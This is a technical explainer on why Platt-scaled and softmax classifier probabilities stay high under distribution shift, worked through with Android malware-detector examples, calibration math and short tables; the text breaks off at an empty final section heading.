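# Why Platt-scaled and softmax probabilities stay high under distribution shift, and when they mislead

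## How a classifier score becomes a probability

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers first compute a raw number, called the score, and many then convert it into a probability for each class. The probability of the predicted class is the classifier's confidence, and operators rely on it heavily. For example, they may accept every prediction with confidence above 0.9 and send the rest to a human analyst, which researchers call selective classification. This works only if the classifier's errors tend to have low confidence. Under distribution shift, meaning any difference between the data used to build the classifier and the data it receives in use, confidence often stays close to 1 even on inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

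Drebin is an Android malware detector that turns an app's permissions, API calls (the requests in its code to Android's built-in functions), network addresses and other text strings into a long list of yes-or-no features. It then separates malicious from benign apps with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, trained it on apps from 2010 to 2012, and it caught 92% of the malicious apps held out from the same collection. Jordaney then ran it on 4,500 malicious and 4,500 benign apps from Marvin, a collection that reaches to 2014. It caught 1,610 of the malicious apps, or 36%, and labelled the rest benign. The probabilities came from a fitted curve known as Platt scaling, and Jordaney found that they "tend to be skewed towards high values even when predictions are wrong".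 Jordaney supports this with a plot of their distribution but doesn't count how many missed apps got, say, more than 0.9. Even so, a new kind of malware can be labelled benign with a probability near 1.

The criticism of these probabilities developed in malware research at Royal Holloway, University of London. In *Prescience* (2016), Deo, Dash and colleagues objected that Platt scaling assumes a shape that the data may not have. In *Transcend* (2017), Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues proposed comparing each app statistically with the training data instead, using conformal p-values, which measure how well the app fits each class separately.

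Newer detectors still have the underlying problem. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) followed ten Android malware classifiers over 30 months up to December 2024, updating each monthly with freshly labelled apps. On their main data set, the F1 score, a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms, trended downwards for all ten. The decline was mild or absent on three other data sets, so its size depends a good deal on the apps tested.

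### Platt's sigmoid

An SVM places its boundary to leave a wide gap between the two classes of training examples. The score $s$ of a new example is its signed distance from that boundary, up to a constant factor, and is positive on the malicious side and negative on the benign side. The sign gives the label, but the size has no natural unit, so a score of 1.7 does not by itself correspond to a probability.

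Platt (1999) wanted probabilities because they can feed further calculation. Suppose that an analyst's review costs 1 unit and a missed malicious app costs 50. Accepting the label "benign" without review then pays only if the probability of malice is below 1/50, or 0.02, and a raw score does not tell an operator where that point lies. One way to get probabilities is to train a different classifier that produces them directly. Platt's objection was that this gives up sparseness, the property that an SVM's score depends on only some of the training examples, which keeps new scores cheap to compute. So Platt left the SVM as it was and fitted a small function on top:

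$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(As+B)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the positive class, "malicious" in this example. The fitted $A$ is normally negative, so $p$ rises with $s$. The curve is a sigmoid, or S-shape, that passes through 0.5 at $s=-B/A$ and flattens towards 0 and 1 at the ends. The log-odds are linear in the score, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -(As+B)$. With $A=-2$ and $B=0$, scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.881, 0.982 and 0.998. Each further unit of score multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, however far the score lies from any in the fitting data.

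The two parameters come from maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the known labels most probable. In 2007 Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, set the problem out as minimising

$$F(A,B) = -\sum_i \left[t_i \ln p_i + (1-t_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the sigmoid's output for example $i$ and $t_i$ is a target for that output. Ordinary logistic regression would use a target of 1 for every positive example and 0 for every negative one. Platt pulled both slightly inwards:

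$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

with $N_+$ and $N_-$ the numbers of positive and negative examples. For 98 malicious and 998 benign apps the targets are 0.99 and 0.001. (They match Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for the chance of an event that has so far happened every time, or never.) The adjustment matters most where the scores separate the two classes perfectly. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper curve would then always fit better, and $A$ would run off towards minus infinity until the sigmoid became a step from 0 to 1. With Platt's targets an output of exactly 0 or 1 carries an infinite penalty, so the best $A$ stays finite. The targets do not cap the output, though. A score well beyond those in the fitting data can still produce 0.9999.

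Lin and colleagues proved that $F$ is convex and has a single best pair $(A,B)$ unless all the scores are equal. They also found a bug in Platt's published pseudo-code and some numerical problems. For example, with $A=-64$, $B=0$ and a score of 1, a simple double-precision program computes $1-p$ as exactly zero, while the true value is about $1.6\times10^{-28}$. Their corrected algorithm went into LIBSVM, a software library for SVMs.

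What the fit pins down is visible from the derivatives of $F$. At the minimum,

$$\sum_i (t_i - p_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i s_i(t_i - p_i) = 0$$

The left-hand condition means that the average fitted probability of malice equals the average target, which is almost exactly the share of malicious apps in the fitting set. The right-hand condition means that the two averages are also equal when each example is weighted by its score. Both conditions involve only the examples in the fitting set.

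The choice of fitting set therefore matters, because training pushes apart the SVM's scores on its own training examples, and a sigmoid fitted to those scores would be too steep. Platt's remedy, described in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), was to split the data into three parts, train on two, score the third, and rotate the parts. This removes the bias, but the held-out scores still come from the same collection and the same years as the training data.

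There is also a theoretical case for the S-shape. As Silva Filho and colleagues point out, the sigmoid is exactly right if the scores within each class follow a normal distribution and both classes have the same variance. Write $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the mean scores of the two classes, $\sigma^2$ for the shared variance, and $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ for the class proportions. Bayes' rule then gives

$$A = -\frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma^2}, \qquad B = \frac{\mu_+^2 - \mu_-^2}{2\sigma^2} - \ln\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-}$$

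Under this interpretation, $A$ and $B$ summarize where the old scores lay, how widely they spread, and how common each class was, so they can become outdated when any of these changes.

Real scores need not be normally distributed. Deo and colleagues compared the probabilities from a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, with the actual share of benign apps in the Marvin collection. Platt scaling improved on the forest's raw output, but the result was still quite far from the observed shares. The sigmoid is less justified for a forest than for SVM scores because a forest's output is already between 0 and 1. No choice of $A$ and $B$ makes the sigmoid leave every probability unchanged, so applying it directly to probabilities that are already correct makes them worse.

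### Softmax and temperature scaling

A neural network with $K$ classes computes one score per class. These scores are its logits, $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Platt added his sigmoid to an SVM after training, whereas the softmax is usually part of the network during training. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a log-loss of the same form as $F$, so it shapes the logits and the probabilities together.

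With two classes the softmax is a sigmoid. Dividing numerator and denominator by $\exp(z_1)$ gives

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(z_1-z_2))}$$

which is Platt's formula with the logit difference $z_1-z_2$ as the score, $A=-1$ and $B=0$.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single adjustable number, the temperature $T>0$, before the softmax. The engineer chooses $T$ by minimising the log-loss on held-out data, then applies the same $T$ to every input, however unusual. Silva Filho and colleagues describe it as one of the default methods in deep learning. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 concentrates them on the leading class. For example, the plain softmax turns the logits 4, 1 and 0 into a probability of 0.936 for the leading class, while a temperature of 2 gives the three classes 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. The predicted class never changes, because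 dividing by a positive number leaves the largest logit the largest. For two classes, the method is equivalent to Platt scaling of the logit difference with $A=-1/T$ and $B$ fixed at zero.

### Calibration and ranking

The purpose of both fitted methods is calibration: agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Of the predictions with confidence 0.9, 90% should be right. For a predicted class $\hat{Y}$ and a true class $Y$, the condition is

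$$P(Y=\hat{Y} \mid \text{confidence}=\alpha) = \alpha \quad\text{for every } \alpha$$

Silva Filho and colleagues call this confidence calibration and warn that it is weaker than it looks with three or more classes, because it ignores the probabilities of the classes the classifier did not pick. It also describes a population, so nobody can check it on a single prediction, and a classifier that is calibrated in this sense on apps from 2012 may not be on apps from 2014.

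The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, 600 with confidence 0.95 and 400 with confidence 0.70. If 540 of the 600 are right, their accuracy is 0.90, which is 0.05 below their confidence. If 240 of the 400 are right, their accuracy is 0.60, which is 0.10 below their confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the predictions, so it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Computing it requires the true labels, which operators of a deployed malware detector mostly lack.

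Selective classification also needs a good ranking, in which wrong predictions have lower confidence than right ones, whatever the numerical values. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, gets 800 right, and assigns confidence 0.8 to every one. It is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for ranking because any threshold accepts either all the predictions or none. Suppose a second classifier also gets 800 right, but assigns 0.99 to those and 0.97 to the 200 wrong ones. A threshold of 0.98 keeps every right answer and rejects every error, yet the classifier is poorly calibrated, since its predictions at 0.97 are never right. Its ECE is 0.186 if both values share a bin and 0.202 if they fall into separate bins, so the measure also depends on the choice of bins.

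Refitting a sigmoid can correct the probabilities, but it doesn't change the order of the apps as long as $A$ is negative, because $p$ then rises with $s$. Among the apps that a detector labels benign, those with lower scores therefore get higher confidence. If a malicious app has a lower score than a harmless one, no choice of $B$ and negative $A$ will give the malicious app the higher $p$.

With many classes, temperature scaling can sometimes change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Suppose that one input has a single serious rival class, 4 logits below the top class, while another has nine rivals, each 7 logits below. Their confidences are 0.982 and 0.992. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.881 and 0.786, which reverses their order. But the method isn't designed to produce such swaps, and Herzog and colleagues note that calibration after training rarely alters the ranking.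 They regard ranking error as the main way selective classification fails. Calibration still matters when the probability itself goes into a calculation, as with the review costs above.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A classifier's inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ can drift apart from the training data in different respects, and the standard vocabulary separates three:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone, with $P(Y\mid X)$ fixed. Games come to make up half of an app store where they used to be a tenth, and any given app is as malicious or harmless as before.
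- Label shift is a change in the class proportions alone, with $P(X\mid Y)$ fixed. Malicious apps rise from one in twenty to one in five, and look just like the earlier malicious apps.
- Concept shift is a change in which label goes with a given input, that is, in $P(Y\mid X)$. Analysts decide that an advertising component they used to tolerate counts as malware, and apps containing it change class overnight.

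Papers use different terms for kinds of distribution shift. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) reserves "covariate shift" for cases where the class proportions also stay the same, and treats the evolution of malware over time as a separate but similar category. Security papers more often call every kind of shift "concept drift". Herzog and colleagues say they use "concept drift", "concept shift" and "distribution shift" interchangeably.

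Different kinds of shift need different remedies. Correcting for label shift alone takes little more than arithmetic if the probabilities were calibrated and the new class proportions are known. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a classifier is trained on equal numbers of both classes and is then used where positives are four times as common as negatives. Lowering its decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 corrects for the change.

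In Jordaney's Drebin experiment, both the class proportions and the malicious apps themselves changed. Malicious apps made up 4.3% of the training collection and half of the Marvin test set, which largely explains why 39% of the "benign" labels on Marvin were wrong. At the old proportions, a detector that caught the same 36% of malicious apps would have been wrong on only about 3% of its "benign" labels. But label shift cannot explain why the catch rate fell from 92% to 36%, because that rate is calculated from malicious apps only. Jordaney points to the features, many of which record things like text strings and IP addresses that are likely to change over time.

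## Why a sigmoid fitted on old data gives new data high values

Drebin may label a new malicious app "benign" with a probability near 1. This happens partly because the SVM's score puts the app on the wrong side of the boundary, and partly because the sigmoid turns that score into a probability using two numbers fitted on older apps.

### The sigmoid's only input is the score

The SVM reduces an app's long list of features to one score, and the sigmoid computes a probability from that score alone. With $A$ and $B$ frozen, a score of −2 produces the same probability in 2014 as in 2012. The probability is still right only if it matches the fraction of apps with that score that are malicious, and this fraction can change even if the scores don't.

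Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove the point with a small example. Scores are either 1/4 or 3/4, equally often, and the fitted map leaves them unchanged. In the old data, a quarter of the examples scored 1/4 are positive, as are three quarters of those scored 3/4, so calibration is perfect. In the new data, both scores are as common as before, but three quarters of the examples scored 1/4 are positive, and only a quarter of those scored 3/4 are. Every stated probability is then off by 1/2. Half of all examples are still positive, so neither the scores nor the class proportions would reveal the problem.

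Unlabelled new data can't show what the correct probabilities are unless we assume something about how labels relate to inputs. Suppose all the new inputs look alike, and the true frequency of positives among them is either 1/4 or 3/4. Without new labels, we can't distinguish the two cases, so we have to give the same probability in both. Afrin and Shihab show that this probability is wrong by at least 1/4 in at least one of them.

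Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt's sigmoid to a language model's probabilities in one domain and applied it in another. The eight models they tested graded other models' answers, stating the probability that each answer was correct, in eight domains that included mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. In 34% of 448 such transfers, the Brier score (the mean squared difference between probability and outcome) was worse than with the grader's raw probabilities. Sigmoids fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain gave a worse score than the raw probabilities in only 12% of cases, even though the transferred sigmoids had been fitted on 24 answers. This suggests that the change of domain did more damage than the small samples, but the 95% intervals around the two percentages are wide and overlap.

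Fixed maps work well when the relation between score and label stays the same. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) compares several of them with a method that also uses unlabelled questions from the new domain. Under shift, that method had a lower average loss than every fixed map in all six comparisons. Within a single domain, its average loss was within 0.0004 of a fixed increasing map's.

### An accurate classifier has to report high confidence

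On the old data, high confidence is usually correct. Write $C$ for a classifier's confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, then $P(\text{correct}\mid C)=C$, and averaging over all predictions gives

$$E[C] = E\big[P(\text{correct}\mid C)\big] = P(\text{correct})$$

Without shift, a calibrated model's average confidence therefore equals its accuracy, as Moreo (2025) states in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*. If the model is right 97% of the time, its average confidence is 0.97.

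Few of its predictions can be far below that average. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative can exceed a given level only so often, and the limit is its mean divided by the level. Here the quantity is the shortfall $1-C$, whose mean is 0.03:

$$P(C<0.7) \le P(1-C\ge 0.3) \le \frac{E[1-C]}{0.3} = \frac{0.03}{0.3} = 0.10$$

At most 10% of the predictions can have confidence below 0.7. By the same calculation, at most 30% can have confidence below 0.9.

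Now suppose the new apps have the same spread of scores as the old ones, but accuracy on them is 60%. Average confidence is still 0.97, because it depends only on the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average probability and actual frequency, so here it is at least 0.37. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes average confidence as a common estimate of accuracy when labels are missing. In this example, it would give an estimated accuracy of 97%.

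A sigmoid with lower outputs would not have been a better choice at the time of fitting, because only the old apps had labels. An average output of 0.60 would match accuracy on the new apps but be 37 percentage points too low on the old ones.

Unequal class sizes raise confidence further. Malicious apps made up 4.3% of Drebin's training collection, so a detector that labeled every app benign would have been right 95.7% of the time. If it reported a confidence of 0.957 for each app, it would have been calibrated without detecting any malware.

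### Only scores near the boundary get low confidence

Take the example sigmoid from before, with $A=-2$ and $B=0$. It gives confidence below 0.9 only where the odds are less than 9 to 1 either way, which requires

$$|s| < \frac{\ln 9}{2} \approx 1.10$$

Confidence is below 0.99 only for scores within 2.30 of the sigmoid's midpoint, on either side. The same rule applies to an app unlike any in the training data, so it gets confidence below 0.99 only if its score happens to fall in that range.

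Few apps may fall in the low-confidence band even when the sigmoid is exactly right. For example, a detector's scores might be normally distributed with mean −4 for benign apps and mean 4 for malicious apps, both with a standard deviation of 2. If the classes are equally common, the correct sigmoid has $A=-8/4=-2$ and $B=0$. The detector is then right 97.7% of the time, and only 6.8% of apps get confidence below 0.9.

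A steeper slope, $-A$, makes the band narrower. On perfectly separated fitting data, only Platt's smoothed targets keep the slope finite, and many implementations omit the smoothing, according to *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024). Without it, the slope on such data depends on when the fitting program stops, or on another penalty its designers added.

Even with the smoothing, the slope on separated data depends heavily on the size of the fitting set. In the simplest case, all $N$ malicious apps score 1 and all $N$ benign apps score −1. The sigmoid's two parameters are enough to match both targets, so the fitted probability at a score of 1 is $(N+1)/(N+2)$. The odds there are $N+1$, so the slope is $\ln(N+1)$ and $B$ is zero. The table shows the effect on an app with a score of 0.5, where the fitting set has no examples.

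| Apps per class | Slope | Confidence at a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.99 |

Adding more apps at 1 and −1 provides good evidence about apps with those scores, but little about an app halfway between the boundary and the malicious class. The sigmoid's confidence for that app still rises from 0.77 to 0.99. Real classes usually overlap somewhat, and the misclassified examples then keep the slope from getting as steep. The closer a detector comes to separating its fitting data perfectly, the more its intermediate probabilities depend on the smoothing.

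### How far the sigmoid's shape is to blame

Silva Filho and colleagues cite the shape of the sigmoid as a separate cause. They write that it effectively pushes probabilities away from the centre, which may lead to overconfidence. Platt scaling did little to correct an artificial classifier they had designed to be overconfident, and it made a small neural network's calibration worse in several regions.

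In both tests the number going into the sigmoid was already a probability, which can greatly affect how well Platt scaling works. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, and on two-class problems it tried Platt scaling on both probabilities and their log-odds. The method worsened the predictions of standard models on one large group of data tables when applied directly to probabilities, but it ranked among the three best methods on average over three groups of tests when applied to log-odds. On log-odds, a slope of 1 with no offset leaves every probability unchanged, and a smaller slope pulls it towards 0.5, so the method can correct overconfidence. SVM scores are unbounded, as log-odds are, so the survey's objection applies less to them.

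The sigmoid's shape can still be wrong for SVM scores. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) analyzes the case where the scores of the two classes are normally distributed with different variances. The log-odds then contain a term in $s^2$, which Platt's formula lacks. Suppose that benign scores have mean −4 and standard deviation 2, as before, malicious scores have mean 4 and standard deviation 4, and the classes are equally common. As the score decreases from the boundary, the probability of malice falls to 3.4% at about −6.7, then rises to 33% at −12 and 84% at −14, because the malicious scores are more spread out. The fitted sigmoid keeps falling instead, so it gives the app at −14 higher confidence in "benign" than any of the others.

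Such errors are easy to overlook on old data. In this example, only about one app in 30,000 from either class scores below −12, so scores that low hardly affect the fit or a later test. If new apps' scores shift into that range, the errors become common.

Platt scaling is not guaranteed to produce calibrated probabilities, even without shift. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) constructs a case in which the best possible sigmoid, fitted on unlimited data, remains miscalibrated. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) identifies conditions under which Platt scaling becomes calibrated as the held-out set grows. The sigmoid's shape may therefore add to overconfidence, but even a curve that fitted the old data perfectly would become miscalibrated once the relation between score and label changed.

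### When the class proportions change

Label shift is the easiest case to calculate. The scores within each class stay the same, so each score favours malice over harmlessness as strongly as before, and only the starting odds differ:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'_+/\pi'_-}{\pi_+/\pi_-}$$

Here $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the old shares of malicious and benign apps, and $\pi'_+$ and $\pi'_-$ are the new ones. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on data with 50% malware and use it where 10% of apps are malicious. The starting odds of malice fall from 1 to 1/9, so the detector's stated odds should be divided by 9. A stated probability of 0.9 means odds of 9, which become 1, so the correct probability is 0.5. A stated 0.99 should be about 0.92. This agrees with Silva Filho and colleagues' rule for moving the decision threshold, which puts the new threshold for calling an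 app malicious at 0.9.

The same shift makes the detector underconfident in its "benign" labels. Where it gives "benign" a probability of 0.9, the correct value is about 0.99. Average confidence can therefore look reasonable even when the detector is badly overconfident in its malware alarms.

In Jordaney's experiment the proportions moved the other way, from 4.3% malware in the training collection to 50% in the test set. This multiplies the odds that a sample is malware by about 22. If a sigmoid was calibrated at the old proportions, a "benign" label given a probability of 0.99 would be correct only about 82% of the time after the change, even if the new malware looked just like the old.

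On the log-odds scale, the change in class proportions only shifts $B$. Dividing the odds by 9 adds $\ln 9$ to $B$ and leaves $A$ unchanged. The frozen sigmoid is therefore wrong only in its value of $B$, which several methods correct by estimating the new proportions from unlabelled data.

Engineers sometimes create label shift on purpose by undersampling, which means discarding most examples of the more common class before training. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* examines the usual fix, a sigmoid fitted to the model's output probabilities, and proves that it cannot fully correct even a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly. The correction requires shifting the log-odds, which a sigmoid of the raw probabilities cannot do. The sigmoid generally still improves calibration because the undersampled model greatly overestimates the probability of the rarer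 class, and this improvement can hide the remaining error.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Under covariate shift, an app with given features is as likely to be malicious as before. Calibration may still fail, because apps with different features can share a score, and the calibrated probability at that score is an average over all of them.

Take the apps that score −2, to which the example sigmoid gives a 1.8% probability of malice. Suppose that 90% of them used to be simple tools, of which 1% were malicious, and 10% were games, of which 9% were malicious:

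$$0.9\times 0.01 + 0.1\times 0.09 = 0.018$$

The stated probability is exactly right. Games then become popular, and the proportions reverse. Neither category has become more dangerous, but the average risk is now $0.1\times0.01+0.9\times0.09=0.082$. The detector still reports 98.2% for "benign", although its error rate at that score has risen from 1.8% to 8.2%.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the exact condition. Under covariate shift, the relation between score and label stays the same if and only if, at every score, the inputs with that score have the same average true probability in the old and new data. The mix of inputs can change as long as this average doesn't. In the example, a different mix of tools and games at a score of −2 would do no harm if both had the same rate of malice at that score, or if the score captured everything about an app that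 bears on its label.

Dong and colleagues give a case in which the inputs shift but calibration does not change. The old inputs are centred on −0.5 and the new ones on 0.5, but both the classifier's probability and the true probability depend only on the distance from zero. The classifier therefore gives inputs of 1 and −1 the same probability, 0.75, and the true probability for both is 0.5. Its error at that score is 0.25 before and after the shift, whichever of the two inputs becomes more common.

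### When new malware uses unseen features

Drebin's SVM is linear, so its score is a weighted sum of features:

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if the app has feature $j$ and 0 if it does not, $w_j$ is the learned weight, and $b$ is a constant. Training builds an SVM's weights by adding and subtracting the feature vectors of training examples, so a feature that no training app had gets a weight of exactly zero. A text string or network address missing from the detector's feature list also adds nothing to the score.

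A new malicious app might contact a server nobody has seen before and load hidden code through an unfamiliar API call. Both features have zero weight, so only the app's ordinary features and $b$ affect its score. If the app asks for internet access (weight 0.5), has a settings screen (−1.0) and includes a popular advertising library (−1.5), and $b$ is zero, its score is −2. The example sigmoid then gives "benign" a probability of 0.982. A harmless app with the same three ordinary features would get the same probability.

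The 98.2% was correct for the old data, where 982 of every 1,000 apps with this score were harmless. If a new malware campaign adds 500 apps with the same ordinary features, the detector still reports 98.2%, but only 982 of the 1,500 apps, or 65%, are harmless.

*Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) illustrates concept shift with a case of this kind, a new malware family that the chosen features cannot distinguish from benign apps. Whether this counts as concept shift depends on what is treated as the input. If the input is just the detector's features, the label for a given input has changed. If it also includes the new server and API call, the app is a new kind of input, and the old apps keep their labels. Barbero and colleagues warn that in practice it can be extremely hard to tell how much of the error comes from each kind of shift.

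The linear model also shows why drifting malware tends to move towards the benign side. Malware authors want to evade detection, so they have reason to hide the features that detectors use to recognize malware. Those features have positive weights, so hiding them lowers the score.

### When confidence does fall

A frozen sigmoid can produce values that are too low. Afrin and Shihab fitted each sigmoid on every domain except the one where they applied it, and accepted an answer when its probability was at least 0.5. They accepted 74% of answers using the graders' raw probabilities and 37% after applying the sigmoid. The average loss from these decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728, where rejecting an answer counts as a loss of 0.5.

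More often, confidence falls because the scores move towards the boundary, for example when new malware has lost some of its telltale features but kept others. The table uses the detector with class means of −4 and 4 to show how much warning an operator would get as the scores of malicious apps drift step by step towards the benign side. The standard deviation of their scores stays at 2, the sigmoid does not change, and all figures are for malicious apps only.

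| Mean score of malicious apps | Caught | Average confidence | Confidence below 0.9 | Share of missed apps with confidence above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.98 | 7% | 24% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 0.92 | 27% | 38% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.87 | 42% | 58% |
| −2 | 15.9% | 0.92 | 27% | 80% |
| −4 | 2.3% | 0.98 | 7% | 95% |

Confidence drops at first. When the malicious apps are centred on the boundary, 42% of them have confidence below 0.9 and would go to an analyst, up from 7%. The drop is still far too small, since average confidence is 0.87 and the detector is right only half the time. More than half of the missed apps have confidence above 0.9, because the scores spread well beyond the narrow band. As the drift continues, the apps leave the band on the other side and confidence rises again. At a mean score of −4, they score just as benign apps do, and average confidence is back at 0.98 while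 the detector catches one malicious app in 44.

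## What probabilities that sum to one cannot express

A malware detector's probabilities for "malicious" and "benign" always add up to one, so it cannot give both labels a low probability, however unusual the app. Jordaney treats this as a basic weakness of using probabilities to judge predictions on new software. Similar explanations are common for neural networks. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) attributes high confidence on unrelated inputs to the softmax having to divide all its probability among known classes. The constraint hides whether an input resembles anything in the training data, but it cannot by itself make a probability close to 1.

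### Two classes and an object from neither

Jordaney considers an object that belongs to neither of a classifier's two classes. If the classifier gives one class a probability near 0, the other must get a probability near 1, because the two sum to one. An operator who takes this as strong evidence for the remaining class will be misled. Conformal p-values avoid the problem because they need not sum to one, so both can be low.

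The arithmetic is correct, and it applies to Platt scaling, where the sigmoid gives one class probability $p$ and the other $1-p$. But the argument assumes that one of the probabilities is near 0. This doesn't follow from the object belonging to neither class, since the classifier could give each class 0.5.

Objects that belong to none of the classes are also more common in some tasks than in others. A program that sorts Windows malware into known families will sooner or later receive a sample from a new family. An Android app is either malicious or not, so when Drebin labels new malware "benign", the error isn't due to a missing class. But because the two probabilities must sum to one, they cannot show that the app resembles neither the malicious nor the benign apps in the training data.

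Jordaney tested the many-family case by leaving a family called Tracur out of a Windows malware classifier's training data. The classifier spread its probabilities for Tracur files unevenly over the other families, and some exceeded 0.5. This is enough to cause wrong labels, but the effect is weaker than the jump to 1 in the two-class argument.

### What the softmax discards

A softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels:

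$$\frac{\exp(z_k+c)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j+c)}=\frac{e^c\exp(z_k)}{e^c\sum_j\exp(z_j)}=p_k$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves softmax probabilities unchanged, so logits of 10 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of −2 and −10, namely 0.9997 and 0.0003. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out that this constant can differ from one input to the next. A network could therefore give every unfamiliar input much lower logits than every familiar one without any difference in its probabilities.

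The softmax discards exactly one number per input. Each logit equals $\ln p_k + c$, where $c$ is the same for every class and can't be recovered from the probabilities. Temperature scaling can't recover it either, because dividing the logits by $T$ turns $c$ into $c/T$, which cancels when the softmax normalizes.

Bayes' rule loses the same kind of information. Let $p(x\mid k)$ be the likelihood of an input under class $k$, meaning how probable its features are for a member of that class. With two equally common classes,

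$$P(1\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid 1)}{p(x\mid 1)+p(x\mid 2)}$$

Suppose that ordinary apps have likelihoods of around $10^{-10}$ under their own class, since any particular combination of many features is improbable. A strange new app has likelihoods of $10^{-30}$ and $10^{-34}$ under the two classes, so it fits both very poorly. Its probability of belonging to the better-fitting class is still 0.9999. An ordinary app with likelihoods of $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-14}$ gets the same probability, because the result depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods, which is 10,000 to 1 for both apps.

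The same thing can happen with the detector whose scores average −4 for benign apps and 4 for malicious ones, with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 20 is eight standard deviations above the malicious average and twelve above the benign one, so no training app is likely to have scored near it. The sigmoid still gives a probability that the app is malicious within about $4\times10^{-18}$ of 1, and this probability is correct if the two normal distributions are.

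### The probability assumes a known class

These probabilities are correct under what *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the closed set assumption. A classifier trained on cats and dogs, for example, implicitly assumes that no other classes exist. *SmoothOperator* (2026) makes the condition explicit by writing the classifier's output as $p(y\mid x,\,y\in\mathcal{C})$, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of known classes. It uses a separate score to decide whether the input belongs to any of them. Getting the probability of a class without the condition takes both parts:

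$$P(k\mid x)=P(\text{known}\mid x)\times P(k\mid x,\text{known})$$

Suppose a family classifier receives 1,000 files with identical features. Only 400 come from families it was trained on, and 392 of those belong to family A. A probability of 0.98 for family A is exactly right for those 400 files, but only 39% of all 1,000 files belong to family A.

If every old file came from a known family, $P(\text{known}\mid x)$ was 1 and the two probabilities were equal, so calibration on the old data can't reveal the gap between them. The classifier can pass every test on that data and still mislead an operator who reads 0.98 as a sign that the file closely resembles family A.

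### The constraint allows an even split

When $K$ class probabilities sum to one, the largest is at least $1/K$, so confidence cannot fall below 0.5 with two classes or 0.002 with 500. An operator would not accept a prediction at either level.

An unfamiliar input can also receive this minimum. If Drebin's constant $b$ is zero, an app with none of the features the SVM has weights for scores 0, and the example sigmoid gives both labels 0.5. An app with strong evidence that it is malicious and equally strong evidence that it is harmless gets the same result. The operator can't tell whether the evidence is conflicting or missing, but in both cases the low confidence would send the app to an analyst.

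High confidence requires a gap between the logits. With two classes, a confidence of 0.99 requires a logit difference of $\ln 99$, or 4.6. With $K$ classes whose losing logits are all equal, the difference has to be $\ln(99(K-1))$, which is 10.8 for 500 classes. Adding classes therefore makes high confidence harder to reach. Requiring the probabilities to sum to one does not create the gap. In neural networks, it comes from how the network computes logits for inputs far from the training data.

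How often this happens varies. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) trained softmax classifiers on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and tested them on classes similar to the known ones, such as bird species missing from the training data. Their acceptance rates imply that confidence reached 0.9 on about 37% of the unknown bird images, 36% of the unknown aircraft and 28% of the unknown images from ImageNet, a general photo collection. These rates are far too high for a selective classifier, but the probabilities also had to sum to one for the remaining unknown images, which got lower confidence.

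### Separate sigmoids for each class

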